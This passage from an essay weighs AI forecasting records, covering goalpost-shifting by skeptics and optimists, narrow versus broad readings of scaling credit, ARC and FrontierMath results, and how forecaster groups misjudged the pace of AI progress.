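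The test works well for anyone who did hold the earlier view. It is less fair to skeptics as a group, because a group can appear to move the goalposts even if none of its members do. One critic might say that AI will never write a proof, and another that it will never run a company. Once AI writes a proof, the first may fall silent while the second keeps talking. An observer who treats them both as "the skeptics" will see a new demand replacing an old one. Showing that somebody changed their standard requires two statements by the same person.

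Optimists also shift their standards. Musk promised a robotaxi fleet for 2020, and anyone who counts Tesla's Austin service of late 2025 as that fleet has changed the meaning of the promise as well as the date, because the service had an employee in every car. Waymo's service is a stronger case, but calling it self-driving requires a definition that allows remote staff to help.

The definition of "general intelligence" is even more flexible. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, while OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI highlighted Astra's 99.9 percent score but reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that is closer to the company's own definition. A developer that can choose the benchmark after seeing the scores can pick one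 on which its model did well.

### Who gets the credit

Even when both sides agree that models have passed a predicted ceiling, they may disagree about whether scaling was responsible. In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He had said that adding data and computing to existing language models would not lead to general intelligence and that new techniques would be necessary. He considered models that reason before answering to be such a technique. He also counted the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as partly neurosymbolic, because explicit rules checked some of its answers during training.

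That last example uses the term too loosely. The rules were used during training to determine which answers to reward, and the finished model runs without them. Marcus has a better example in Lean, the symbolic checker used for the formal proofs.

Defenders of scaling define it more broadly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress he identified in March 2025: initial training on text, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computing when answering, and software that lets models work as agents. He had called agents "the next stage of scaling". All four rely on learned models, and developers can extend each by spending more on computing.

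The table applies both readings to predicted ceilings that AI systems have since passed. Only bigger models with more data and training count under the narrow reading. The broad reading also includes reasoning, tools and teams of agents.

| What systems were not supposed to do | Main changes that made it possible | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses of new verbs | A different network design | No | No |
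| Long SCAN commands | A better prompt and a stronger model | Partly | Partly |
| Pictures with several specified parts | Newer models of a different kind | Unclear | Probably |
| Major new proofs | Reasoning, many agents, a proof checker | Partly | Yes |
| Long, correct pieces of work | Larger models, reasoning, tools | Partly | Yes |
| ARC puzzles and games | Reasoning, memory, training on similar puzzles | Partly | Yes |

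Scaling gets full credit for none of the six on the narrow reading, but it gets credit for three, and probably a fourth, on the broad one. The choice of reading also affects Marcus's record. His claim that scaling alone will not produce trustworthy general AI has held so far on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it is a much bolder claim that nobody can score yet.

Either reading can become impossible to refute. If every method that uses a lot of computing counts as scaling, any success counts as evidence for scaling. If every change other than size counts as a new technique, no success can prove Marcus wrong, because developers never change only the size.

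Experiments that vary one thing at a time are more useful than definitions, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra nearly do this. Under standard conditions, raising the model's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 35.2 to 62.7 percent. Turning on the adapter with no reasoning effort raised the score to 96.7 percent, at less than half the cost of the same run without the adapter. Memory therefore mattered more than extra reasoning. But the same two memory settings had only tripled the score of OpenAI's previous model, which started below 14 percent, so the stronger model must also have contributed a good deal.

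Zeng and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33 percent on the public games, scored 95.35 percent when the software made it write out each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reran the games it did badly on with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which raised the result somewhat. Marcus could reasonably call this system neurosymbolic, but a defender of scaling could answer that the neural network wrote the symbolic part.

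Results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles suggest that neither neural networks nor non-neural methods are enough alone. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, the program scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The network had scored 24 percent in the 2025 final. Network size was not decisive either. A network with 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the 2025 winner, scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 public leaderboard.

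### How groups of forecasters did

Individual critics and companies have reputations to protect, so the records of larger groups are a useful check. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

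Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. Models had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and they reached 94 percent by September 2026. He attributes part of his error to treating percentage points as equal steps. Progress had followed a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent was as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

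The biggest miss was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 28 years earlier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

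Most of Todd's items concern average scores or revenue, so they test objections about performance ceilings much more than objections about rare failures. The main exception is METR's 80 percent time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. This counts against the view that reliability would barely improve, although one failure in five is still far too many for work that nobody checks.

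Other tallies are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, very close to the actual 40.7. Forecasts for most other benchmarks were fairly close, though the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. An earlier survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded six years later that they had got the pace about right. By contrast, AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while experts asked in 2022 had expected this in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

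Outspoken optimists did badly. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts, and only the one about the Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a very small and biased sample, but they are a reminder that the slow forecasts in Todd's review came mostly from people who were trying to be moderate.

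Gwern, who defended scaling early and later judged the bet on pictures, made forecasts about performance ceilings that have held up better than his forecast about reliability. In 2022 he expected large language models and image generators to keep improving with scale, and they did. He also expected the largest vision models to become resistant to adversarial examples without special research. In a 2025 note he called that forecast not yet proven and said researchers had largely abandoned the line of work. He was skeptical about driverless cars, expecting no major progress within two years because they require extreme reliability.

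Deep learning's record of beating skeptics can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that its early victories came in areas such as Go and image recognition, where the right answer is clear and developers can collect plenty of examples. But complex models hardly beat simple statistical formulas at predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Even an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change that, because the facts that decide a person's future may not be in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that researchers who are used to working on advertising, where mistakes do little harm, tend to declare a problem solved once a benchmark score is high.

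Their essay, from about 2022, described deep learning as working well in a limited set of domains. That set is much larger now, and Waymo's injury record has weakened their example of driverless cars. Their warning about extrapolation also applies to skeptics. If an objection about rare failures has held for several generations of models, that is weak evidence that it will hold for the next one, unless someone has measured how fast the failure rate is falling.
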